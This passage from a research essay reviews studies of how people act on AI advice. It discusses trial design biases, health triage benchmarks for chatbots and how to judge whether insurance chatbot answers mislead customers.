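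*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) uses the Dane County bail trial to explain how an experiment's design can change how people respond to an algorithm. The judge in that trial saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score only half the time may choose to ignore it. In one of the paper's models, a judge follows the algorithm only once she has seen its scores in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows her scores in half of her cases would find no effect, although she would follow every recommendation after a full rollout.

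Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less to an algorithm as it flags more people as high-risk, or as they see it make more mistakes. Evaluators influence the number of both flags and mistakes when they choose the algorithm and its alert threshold. These models describe how a judge might behave, but don't show that the judge in the trial behaved this way. Researchers who analyzed the trial earlier found no signs that seeing scores in some cases had affected others, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect them.

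Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three ways people might adapt. The table applies their formulas to a long trial with an AI that is right 75% of the time and assists half of all decisions. It assumes fairly strong adaptation and no loss of skill, and gives the bias in percentage points of accuracy.

| How people adapt | Effect of full exposure | Error of a case-by-case trial |
|---|---|---|
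| They agree with the AI more and more, right or wrong | +10 | −5 |
| They agree less each time they see it make a mistake | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| They learn to tell its right advice from its wrong advice | +20 | −10 |

In each case the trial misses half of the adaptation because participants get half of the exposure. Agreeing blindly improves accuracy in the first row because the model assumes that people's agreement with the AI doesn't depend on whether it is right. Under that assumption, agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right can only help. Real users who already catch some of its mistakes could become less accurate by agreeing more.

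The double wedge avoids this bias, but its estimates of the global effect are noisier, and in a small trial the noise can add more error than the bias would. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of people who agree more and more with the AI, the double wedge had the smaller overall error only with more than about 175 participants when adaptation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. When people reacted to the AI's mistakes, the double wedge needed more than 5,800 participants to have the smaller error, even with strong adaptation. For most trials, then, the reason to use the double wedge is to measure the other three effects, which a case-by-case trial can't do without strong assumptions.

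Few researchers look for these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. All the trials included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after people lost access to it. In 52 trials, researchers randomised whether participants had the algorithm for each case. In another 65, each participant worked for one period with the algorithm and another without it, so those who had it first may have carried new habits into the period without it.

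The count of 51 is approximate. An AI tool searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and one of the researchers then checked the extraction. She changed the entry on repeated use for 36 trials, so a second reader might well have got a slightly different number. But the count would have to contain a great many errors for the true share to be a majority rather than about 19%.

Wang and Baiocchi's framework covers AI that gives a single recommendation, such as "treat" or "don't treat", and stays the same throughout the trial. LLMs instead write long answers that depend on how the user asks, and they may adjust to what they have learned about the user while the user is also adapting to them. An evaluator could fix the model's version and switch off its memory, but would then be testing a different product from the one people use. The four comparisons still make sense for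 a chatbot, and they help show what long-term studies of LLM advice have measured.

### Weeks after a conversation

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined what people do after talking to an AI. The team was mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. They recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. In July 2025, most participants talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

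By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Among those who had discussed a problem, the share was 77.7% if the chatbot had received personal information about them and 73.6% if it had not. An LLM rated what was at stake in the advice, and people were about as likely to report following high-stakes advice as trivial advice.

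All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody observed what people did. Luettgau and colleagues note that participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The 59.5% in the control group suggests that people say yes to this question fairly easily. The control group also can't show what people would have done about the same problem without the AI. Someone who went to the doctor after the chatbot suggested it may have been planning to go anyway. A third group that wrote about a personal problem without getting any advice would help to separate the effect of the advice from what people would have done anyway.

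Following the advice did not seem to make people better off. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. Those who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but the same was true of people who had followed tips about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

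The conversations were also safer than ordinary ones, because a second model checked every reply and blocked harmful advice. It rarely had to block a reply, and the researchers estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

Participants had only one session, so the study shows how long the effects of a single conversation last, but not whether their trust in the chatbot would have risen or fallen over repeated sessions.

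### Five days with a personalised chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of repeated use, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. For the second, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for the third, it received a profile based on a long survey participants had filled in beforehand. Of the 1,107 people who began, 999 finished, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

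In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more competent and more useful. They also agreed more with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today", by about 0.08 points per day on a seven-point scale. Personalisation did not affect how quickly ratings of closeness, competence or usefulness rose.

On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than the others, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. The gap then narrowed, especially in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you from the start may feel intrusive. This can't easily explain the result in the memory group, since its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also note that the personalised chatbots had different instructions,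 which alone may have made their advice less welcome.

The statement "I would act on the advice" expresses an intention, so it is weaker evidence than the reports Luettgau and colleagues collected weeks later. The researchers observed behaviour in only two ways. The first was a task after the final session, in which participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and believed they would earn money for each physically possible use. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread. The three groups accepted about the same number of these ten.

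This is limited evidence about over-reliance. Participants did the task only once, so the results can't show whether five days of use had changed anything. The task is also very different from relationship advice, and it is debatable whether some of the "impossible" uses are impossible. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, but the researchers counted this use as a mistake.

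The second observation was that people revealed personal things more often over the five days, according to an LLM's count from their conversations. The count rose in all groups and fastest in the memory group, although people in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking different people for advice. After the five days, the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts than before. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. If regular chatbot use makes people less willing to consult others, they also lose a way to catch the chatbot's mistakes. But the ratings are again based on what people said they would do, and no group went the five days without a chatbot, so the decline may have had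 another cause.

The same gap makes it hard to interpret the growing willingness to act on advice. The topic changed every day. The researchers' list began with what makes a healthy relationship and ended with planning a difficult conversation with someone, which is much easier to act on. If participants worked through the list in order, their reported willingness might have risen even if their attitude to the chatbot had stayed the same. Everyone was in what Wang and Baiocchi call the "always" group. Some participants could instead have first used the chatbot on day five, to plan the same difficult conversation. If they had been just as willing to act on its advice as people who had used it all week, the topic would explain the rise, and if they had been less willing, the difference would be the effect of habituation.

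## Misleading output in healthcare

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom mostly needs to know whether to wait, book an appointment or go to hospital. A definition of misleading output in healthcare therefore has to start from what the patient concludes they should do. Errors in the biology may do no harm if the patient still sees a doctor in time, but even a fully accurate explanation is dangerous if it leads someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

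The definition also has to distinguish undertriage, which is directing a patient to less urgent care than they need, from overtriage, which is directing them to more urgent care than they need. The two are rarely equally harmful. Sending someone with a cold to the doctor wastes an afternoon and an appointment, but telling someone with a heart attack to rest can kill them. But a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never undertriage anyone, so evaluators have to report both rates.

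Evaluators must also decide whether a missing warning counts as an error. When doctors send a patient home, they usually tell her which changes should bring her back, a practice called safety-netting. *Large language models for late-life depression* scores safety-netting separately from the recommended level of care. ChatGPT recommended an acceptable level of care in 72 of 90 responses. Its safety-netting was complete in 44 of the 60 responses where this was checked, and its crisis response was complete in only 12 of 30.

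### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently patients should seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care for each of the 960 prompts.

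Three doctors independently set the correct level, based on published guidelines and their own expertise. For half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, where only one level was correct.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
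| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health overtriaged 64.8% of the home-care cases, mostly by one level, and sent none of them to the emergency department. The overtriage rate was 95.3% when the vignette contained only symptoms and 34.4% when it included test results. Most people at home have no test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) found the same tendency with descriptions written by real patients. With a standard prompt, ten ChatGPT models, the newest being GPT-5.2, correctly identified only 13.4% of the cases in which the patient could manage without a doctor.

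ChatGPT Health also undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. But those 64 responses concern only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and without him the rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health undertriaged none. It can therefore miss emergencies that are still developing, but 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems and reports that they undertriaged between 4 in 50 high-risk cases (ChatGPT-5.5) and 11 in 50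 (Grok 4.1).

One of the most worrying failures involved a 27-year-old man who wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 variants when he gave only his symptoms, but in none when he added normal blood results. The triage rates don't show this failure because ChatGPT Health recommended the same, acceptable level of care every time.

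According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that millions of people use such tools for triage anyway. That is a good reason to test the chatbot's advice, but an output-only test can't show what those people would do with it. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with the asthma attack from the test to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the test would count as 100 errors. If 60 of them would have gone to the emergency department without the chatbot and only 35 go after reading its answer, the answer has kept 25 people away. If only 10 would have gone and the rest would have waited a week, the same answer could get most of them seen sooner.

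Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because real users leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice, as in the Oxford trial. But real users can also answer a chatbot's questions, whereas the chatbot in the test had to pick a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

### Did the answer format cause the errors?

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 vignettes. The models received each case in its original wording and in a patient's everyday language, and answered either with a letter for one of the four levels or in free text. Two LLMs then converted the free-text answers into letters. The table shows how often the models undertriaged the four emergency vignettes.

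| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | 20.8% | 50.0% |

When the models answered the patient-language versions in free text, every "undertriaged" answer told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically said to check blood sugar and ketones, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. This advice falls between "24–48 hours" and "now", and the scale has no option there. The doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

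Requiring models to answer with a letter doesn't always make them look safer. In a separate experiment with a differently written asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when they answered in their own words. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* that free text raised the accuracy of one small open model and lowered that of two others. The models' internal activity while reading a case indicated whether it was an emergency equally well in both formats. The format therefore seems to mainly affect how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

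These results are a good reason not to quote the 51.6% without its cases and answer format, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers tested other models, and only one doctor reviewed the answers. Each format also produced a new answer, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Ramaswamy and colleagues had acknowledged that a single letter can't capture hedged advice with several contingencies. A doctor might give such advice too, but it works only if the patient can follow it. For example, a patient without ketone strips has to notice the words "or if you cannot check".

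### Sound advice with no clear next step

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) give an example of an answer that is medically defensible but hard to act on. In May 2026 they wrote to ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The answer began with advice to sit or lie down, sip water and eat something light. Next came advice to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a dozen other symptoms. The answer then listed common causes and ended with four questions, including whether they could walk steadily.

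Many people who ask about dizziness are experiencing it for the first time, so a reader could conclude that she should have a snack, call an ambulance or reply to the chatbot. The researchers think the chatbot should have asked its questions first, with a brief safety precaution, because the answers determine what care she needs.

CARE-Bench is a benchmark that gives a model a patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the model's response should communicate one of four actions: give more information, look after yourself, see a doctor, or get urgent care. GPT-5.5 judges which action each response communicates. In the main test, 11 models responded to 269 stages. They communicated the right action 33% to 52% of the time without special instructions, and 46% to 64% of the time when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

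The models performed worst when they had too little information and should have requested more. They did so in 19.0% of these cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. More often, they told the patient to see a doctor. The next table shows error rates for four of the models with the instruction.

| | Missed need for urgent care | Missed need for any professional care | Recommended care unnecessarily or too early |
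|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall score of the 11 models, but someone mainly worried about missed emergencies would prefer GPT-5.5. The last column also includes cases in which a model recommended seeing a doctor before asking enough questions. Some clinicians might consider that a reasonable precaution.

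CARE-Bench included no patients, so it can't show how often readers are confused. GPT-5.5 read each response to the end and picked one action, whereas a dizzy person may stop after the first paragraph. Two human reviewers checked 120 of GPT-5.5's decisions, and one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%. They differed especially over responses that opened with questions or broke off at the length limit. Patients will probably disagree more, since even reviewers with a codebook couldn't always agree on which action a response recommended.

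### Scoring harm from acts and omissions

CARE-Bench measures whether an answer points to the right level of care, but not how much harm a mistake could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measures that harm with a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases from ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes to details that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefits outweighed its harms.

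A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 to 9, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 1 to 3. Ratings of 1 and 9 indicate potentially severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate, and 3 and 7 mild. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8, and severe errors 24.

Take an invented patient with a kidney infection who needs an antibiotic (rated 9), a urine culture (8) and a follow-up call (7), with a total weight of 24 + 8 + 1 = 33. One model recommends the culture and the call but forgets the antibiotic. Its recall, the weighted share of necessary actions it included, is 9/33, or 27%. Its precision, the weighted share of its recommendations that were appropriate, is 100%. Another recommends only the antibiotic and an unnecessary opioid painkiller (rated 2). Its recall is 24/33 (73%) and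 its precision 24/32 (75%). NOHARM combines precision *P* and recall *R* into

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which gives the first model 43% and the second 74%.

In the latest results, from tests run in May and June 2026, the best of 24 systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. As a group, they also had higher F1 scores than the best general-purpose models.

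In one case, two models gave different advice about a woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead more slowly with preventive medication. Wu and colleagues present this as an example of a weaker answer.

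Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models. This comparison is useful for patients who can't see a specialist, but it sets a low standard for those who can.

The rates probably overestimate real harm. They are based on the assumption that a doctor treats the answer as a complete plan, and the LLM that grades the answers often counts an action as omitted if the model only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told.

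Wu and colleagues also ran a trial in which 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The plans written with AI were better, but the doctors often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the AI's plans and the ones the doctors actually wrote. Because NOHARM scores the whole plan, it could also capture indirect effects like those in the sepsis experiment, where advice had effects beyond whether doctors followed it.

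### Agreeing that something is missing

NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings from doctors, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of LLMs to judge harm instead. This can work for omissions only if LLMs notice the same gaps as doctors. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI judges on two collections of answers to patients' questions. Clinicians had either marked what each answer left out or written a list of points a good answer should contain.

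The researchers measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians using the judges would still have to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Even when the judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they gave the same reason in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one example, someone asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that it didn't say when to stop exercising or which conditions make lifting unsafe. If a developer used the judge's comments to improve the chatbot, the new answer would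 be longer but still lack the clinician's warning.

The judges included GPT-5 Mini and two older open models, and stronger models may do better. GPT-5 Mini also compared the reasons, so that step depends on an AI judge too. The 24.6% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two clinicians name the same omission, since the judge's concerns about pregnancy were reasonable.

Automated scoring could still work. NOHARM's grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But its task was easier because doctors had already decided which actions mattered, and it only had to check whether the answer included them. For now, it seems sensible to have doctors list the necessary warnings and an LLM check whether they appear in the answer. Evaluators who want an LLM to write the list as well should compare its reasons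 with those of doctors, because the two can reach the same verdicts using different standards.

### Do warnings about AI help?

If chatbots leave things out, developers could at least warn users to be careful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered experiment with 500 US participants. Of these, 116 saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards that each described a particular risk and gave an example conversation. The risks were either general or specific to health, and some participants also learned how LLMs produce these problems. Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted health conversations.

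The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones. Explaining the causes had no clear additional effect. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use an LLM did not change significantly (3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them). Many wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

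Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought less-informed participants' trust closer to that of better-informed participants. This may well be an improvement, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, because participants never had to accept or reject correct or incorrect answers.

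Lower trust could make decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and users follow 80% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. They then decide correctly 74% of the time. If a warning lowers both rates to 70%, they decide correctly 66% of the time. As with hedged answers, researchers would have to test the warning with both right and wrong advice to learn whether it helps. Everyone in the study also saw some warning, so it can't show whether the standard line has an effect.

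### Scoring one answer in three parts

An evaluator can combine these methods by separately scoring the text, the action readers take from it and the likely harm. Suppose a user writes, "My left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight two days ago. What should I do?" She may have a blood clot, which could travel to her lungs. The evaluator's doctors decide in advance that she should have the leg examined today, and call an ambulance if she becomes breathless or has chest pain. Their view stands in for the ideal standard, which is what she would choose herself in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. The doctors may not all agree, since Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted two levels of urgency for some cases, including a suspected clot.

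The evaluator compares two answers with the same content. Answer A begins with muscle strain and how to rest the leg, and mentions the clot, the examination and the ambulance in its last lines. Answer B begins with those three points.

1. **Text.** The doctors' checklist asks whether the answer mentions a possible clot, says to have the leg examined today, and gives the warning signs for calling an ambulance. Both answers score 3 out of 3.
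2. **Action understood.** The evaluator randomly assigns 300 people to read answer A, read answer B or use whatever they would normally use. She then hides the answers and asks what they would do now, and what would make them call an ambulance.
3. **Likely harm.** Doctors who haven't seen the answers rate the harm each action risks, considering both how likely a clot is and how dangerous a delay would be. The evaluator converts their ratings into points with NOHARM's weights.

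The results might look like this, with 100 people in each group:

| What people would do | Harm points | No AI | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 24 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| See a doctor in the next few days | 8 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Have the leg examined today | 0 | 25 | 18 | 75 |
| Call an ambulance now | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| **Average harm points** | | **10.5** | **14.4** | **2.1** |

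Answer A has a perfect text score but leaves people worse off than no AI, so it is misleading for these readers. The evaluator reports the results of the question about warning signs separately. If 80 readers of answer B could name a warning sign and only 30 readers of answer A could, answer A would also have failed to prepare people for their condition getting worse.

The weights are debatable, and a region with few ambulances might want to penalise unnecessary calls more. If an unnecessary call counted as much as waiting, the averages would be 11.6 without AI, 14.9 for answer A and 4.4 for answer B, so their order would stay the same.

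## Misleading output in insurance

When a customer asks whether her insurance covers something, the full answer is often "it depends". An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses, but not those that fall under the policy's exclusions, which are listed causes or circumstances. The customer usually has to pay the first part of any loss herself, called the excess. The answer can also depend on facts about her, such as how long she left the house empty.

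A customer can misunderstand her home insurance for twenty years and find out only when the insurer refuses a claim. In May 2026 the FCA warned insurers to improve both claims handling and customers' understanding of what they had bought, as Hughes reported in *FCA outlines how insurers must up their claims game* (2026).

### A true answer about water damage

Suppose a homeowner whose policy is up for renewal asks her insurer's chatbot about leaks, and it replies, "Your policy covers water damage." She concludes that the insurer will pay for any water damage. The reply is true, because the insurer pays if a pipe bursts or a washing machine floods the kitchen. But the policy excludes gradual leaks, such as a joint that drips behind a cupboard for months.

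Her belief first affects what she buys. Renewing costs £200 a year, while a rival policy with the same £500 excess costs £240 and also covers gradual leaks. She thinks the two offer the same cover, so she renews. Her pipes are old, and there is a 2% chance each year that a slow leak will do £5,000 of damage. The rival policy would then pay £4,500 after the excess, so the extra cover is worth an average of 0.02 × £4,500 = £90 a year to her and costs only £40.

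A few months later she notices a damp patch under the sink. A plumber would charge £150, but she puts off the repair because she wrongly expects the insurer to pay if it gets worse, and the delay makes the damage more likely.

By the time she claims, the floor has rotted and the repair costs £5,000. The insurer refuses to pay any of it. She would have lost £500 with the rival policy, or £150 if she had called the plumber.

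The opposite mistake is even harder to detect. A neighbour who has read that "leaks are excluded" may pay for the damage from a burst pipe herself, and because she never claims, neither she nor the insurer finds out that the damage was covered. Even the homeowner's mistake would rarely be discovered. If 1,000 customers shared it and 2% of them had a slow leak in a given year, only 20 would find out that year and have a reason to complain.

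The chatbot's answer makes beliefs about burst pipes more accurate and beliefs about slow leaks less accurate, so an evaluator has to ask about both, with cases such as these:

| Case | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A burst hose does £3,000 of damage | The insurer pays £2,500 | She thinks the policy excludes all leaks, or has forgotten the excess |
| A pipe drips behind a wall for three months | The insurer pays nothing | She thinks the policy covers all water damage |
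| A burst pipe does £400 of damage | The insurer pays nothing | She doesn't know how the excess works |
| There is a damp patch under the sink | Have it repaired now | She would let the damage grow |

The contract determines the correct answer in most such cases, so insurance evaluators have a firmer benchmark than many doctors do. Some cases remain unclear, such as a pipe that drips for a week and then bursts. If experienced claims handlers disagree about a case, the evaluator should accept more than one answer or leave the case out.

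### What the law asks of an answer

British financial firms have to present information that is "fair, clear and not misleading". The FCA's Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, has a separate outcome called consumer understanding. According to the FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), customers should get the information they need, at the right time and in a form they can understand, so that they can make properly informed decisions. A lawyer could judge whether "your policy covers water damage" is misleading by comparing it with the policy, but an insurer needs evidence from customers to show that they understand their cover.

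The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) is more explicit that a true statement can mislead. Article 6 treats a commercial practice as misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct", and to cause her to make a transactional decision she would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include whether to buy a product and whether to exercise a contractual right, so the test could apply to both the homeowner's renewal and her neighbour's decision not to claim. The test resembles a counterfactual response comparison, but according to the directive's preamble, the average consumer test is not statistical. Courts and authorities judge how a typical consumer would react, and the directive doesn't require companies to test this on real customers.

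### What counts as evidence of understanding

In September 2025 the FCA surveyed 38 firms, including insurers, banks and lenders, about how they check that customers understand them. Its review, published in March 2026, also draws on its supervisory work and consumer research. The review gives examples of good and poor practice but creates no new requirements.

The FCA wants firms to test communications before and after they change them. One small firm showed its renewal letter to a few customers, two of whom had sight impairments, and learned that the layout was hard to follow. It added a large-print version, a 100-word summary and clearer next steps, then followed up with calls and a short survey. Customers now understood excesses and cancellations better. Other firms had changed their communications but never checked whether the changes helped.

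Another firm tested all new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafted them until these customers correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. The firm chose this target itself, and the FCA doesn't require it. Repeated testing is a good idea, but an average can hide customers' failure to remember the most important point. If a summary of the homeowner's policy had five key points, and everyone remembered four of them but nobody remembered the exclusion for gradual leaks, the score would still be 80%. Even someone who remembers the exclusion may not connect it with the damp patch under her sink. An insurer could address both problems by setting a separate target for each important exclusion and testing whether customers can apply it to specific cases.

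Several firms treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood. The FCA says these don't provide reliable assurance, even for small firms. The water-damage example shows why, because the misleading answer helped to sell the policy and 980 of the 1,000 customers had no reason to complain.

The FCA is less cautious about some of its own examples. It describes a small firm that tested its letters and webpage on three to five customers at a time and then revised them. Repeat contacts later fell, which the FCA takes as a sign of better understanding. That may be right, but the homeowner wouldn't have contacted her insurer again either, because she thought she had her answer.

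The review also found little evidence that all firms looked at results separately for different types of customer. Firms that look only at averages could miss a group that had misunderstood, as with the ten investors who didn't know about the fund's fee.

### When an AI writes the answer

The review mentions chatbots only as one of several tools that firms use to help customers. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA has made no separate rules for AI, so existing rules such as the Consumer Duty apply. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, which LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes as guidance on applying the existing framework. An insurer's chatbot should therefore meet the same standard as its letters.

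The testing methods don't transfer as easily. An insurer can test a renewal letter once and send the same text to everyone, but an LLM may word its answer differently for each customer, so the insurer learns little about the next answer on water damage by testing one good one. The insurer can instead randomly assign customers to one of two versions of the whole chatbot, let them ask about leaks in their own words, and then give them the cases in the table. It could also have the chatbot insert approved wording about gradual leaks whenever someone asks about water, and test at least that part of the answer in advance.

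Customers can also put their questions to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Hughes reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (2026) that in September 2026 the FCA was considering a review of whether its remit should expand as more consumers turn to AI. A month later it urged AI providers to clarify the limits of chatbots' financial guidance, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A general-purpose chatbot may answer without access to the customer's policy, so an answer that is true of most policies could be wrong for that customer.

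### A chatbot for car insurance in Quebec

Since 2019, insurers in Quebec have been able to sell policies online without a human representative, which leaves customers to interpret long contracts on their own. *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Explaining Quebec Insurance* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2026) evaluates a chatbot that explains the province's car insurance. The chatbot finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, which writes the answer.

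The users themselves, 154 students and employees of Laval University, were the judges. Each used the chatbot for 30 minutes and could like, dislike or comment on any answer. They then filled in a 21-question survey about their satisfaction, mental effort, autonomy and sense of risk. Most questions used a seven-point scale of agreement.

Of the chatbot's 3,759 answers, 82% received a positive rating and under 3% a negative one. The paper describes these figures both as users' ratings and as the result of a sentiment analysis of the messages, so it is unclear what they measure. In the survey, most participants found the answers clear and easy to follow. They agreed that the chatbot had improved their understanding, and agreed even more strongly that such a chatbot could make them more autonomous.

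That last item, a self-rating, was the study's only measure of how much participants had learned. Beauchemin and Khoury assessed participants' insurance literacy with 15 agree/disagree questions during recruitment, but the survey afterwards contained no questions about what a policy covers. The study therefore can't show whether the chatbot improved anyone's understanding. People who feel more autonomous without understanding more might buy a policy online that they would otherwise have discussed with someone.

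Misleading answers became known only when users noticed them. One participant reported that the chatbot had invented an exclusion in Quebec's standard car insurance form. Another said it had referred to a very rare contract, which "could have been misleading". A third got two contradictory answers to the same question and wrote that relying on the first would have led to a wrong decision. According to Beauchemin and Khoury, it was the more knowledgeable participants who identified such errors.

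No expert graded the answers in this study, so their error rate is unknown, and the share of negative ratings is a poor substitute. Someone who doesn't know the standard form can't tell that an exclusion is invented, and may well like the answer because it is clear. She might then decide not to make a valid claim, like the homeowner's neighbour. An insurance lawyer could have graded a random sample of the answers, and participants could have decided a few claims with and without the chatbot's help.

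Beauchemin and Khoury call the chatbot a "cognitive equalizer" because the less literate half of participants were more satisfied with it than the more literate half. But participants averaged 73 on the literacy scale, compared with 54 for the Quebec population. If their scores were spread roughly evenly around the average, even the less literate half would have averaged about 61. The researchers, who have received grants from a Canadian insurance company, warn against generalising to less literate customers. They conclude that, because of its errors, the chatbot is not ready for public use without human supervision.

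### Choosing a savings account with a chatbot

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two FCA pilots on consumer guidance, one of which tested attitudes, comprehension and choices separately. Neither pilot was about insurance, but both used tasks that insurers might give an LLM.

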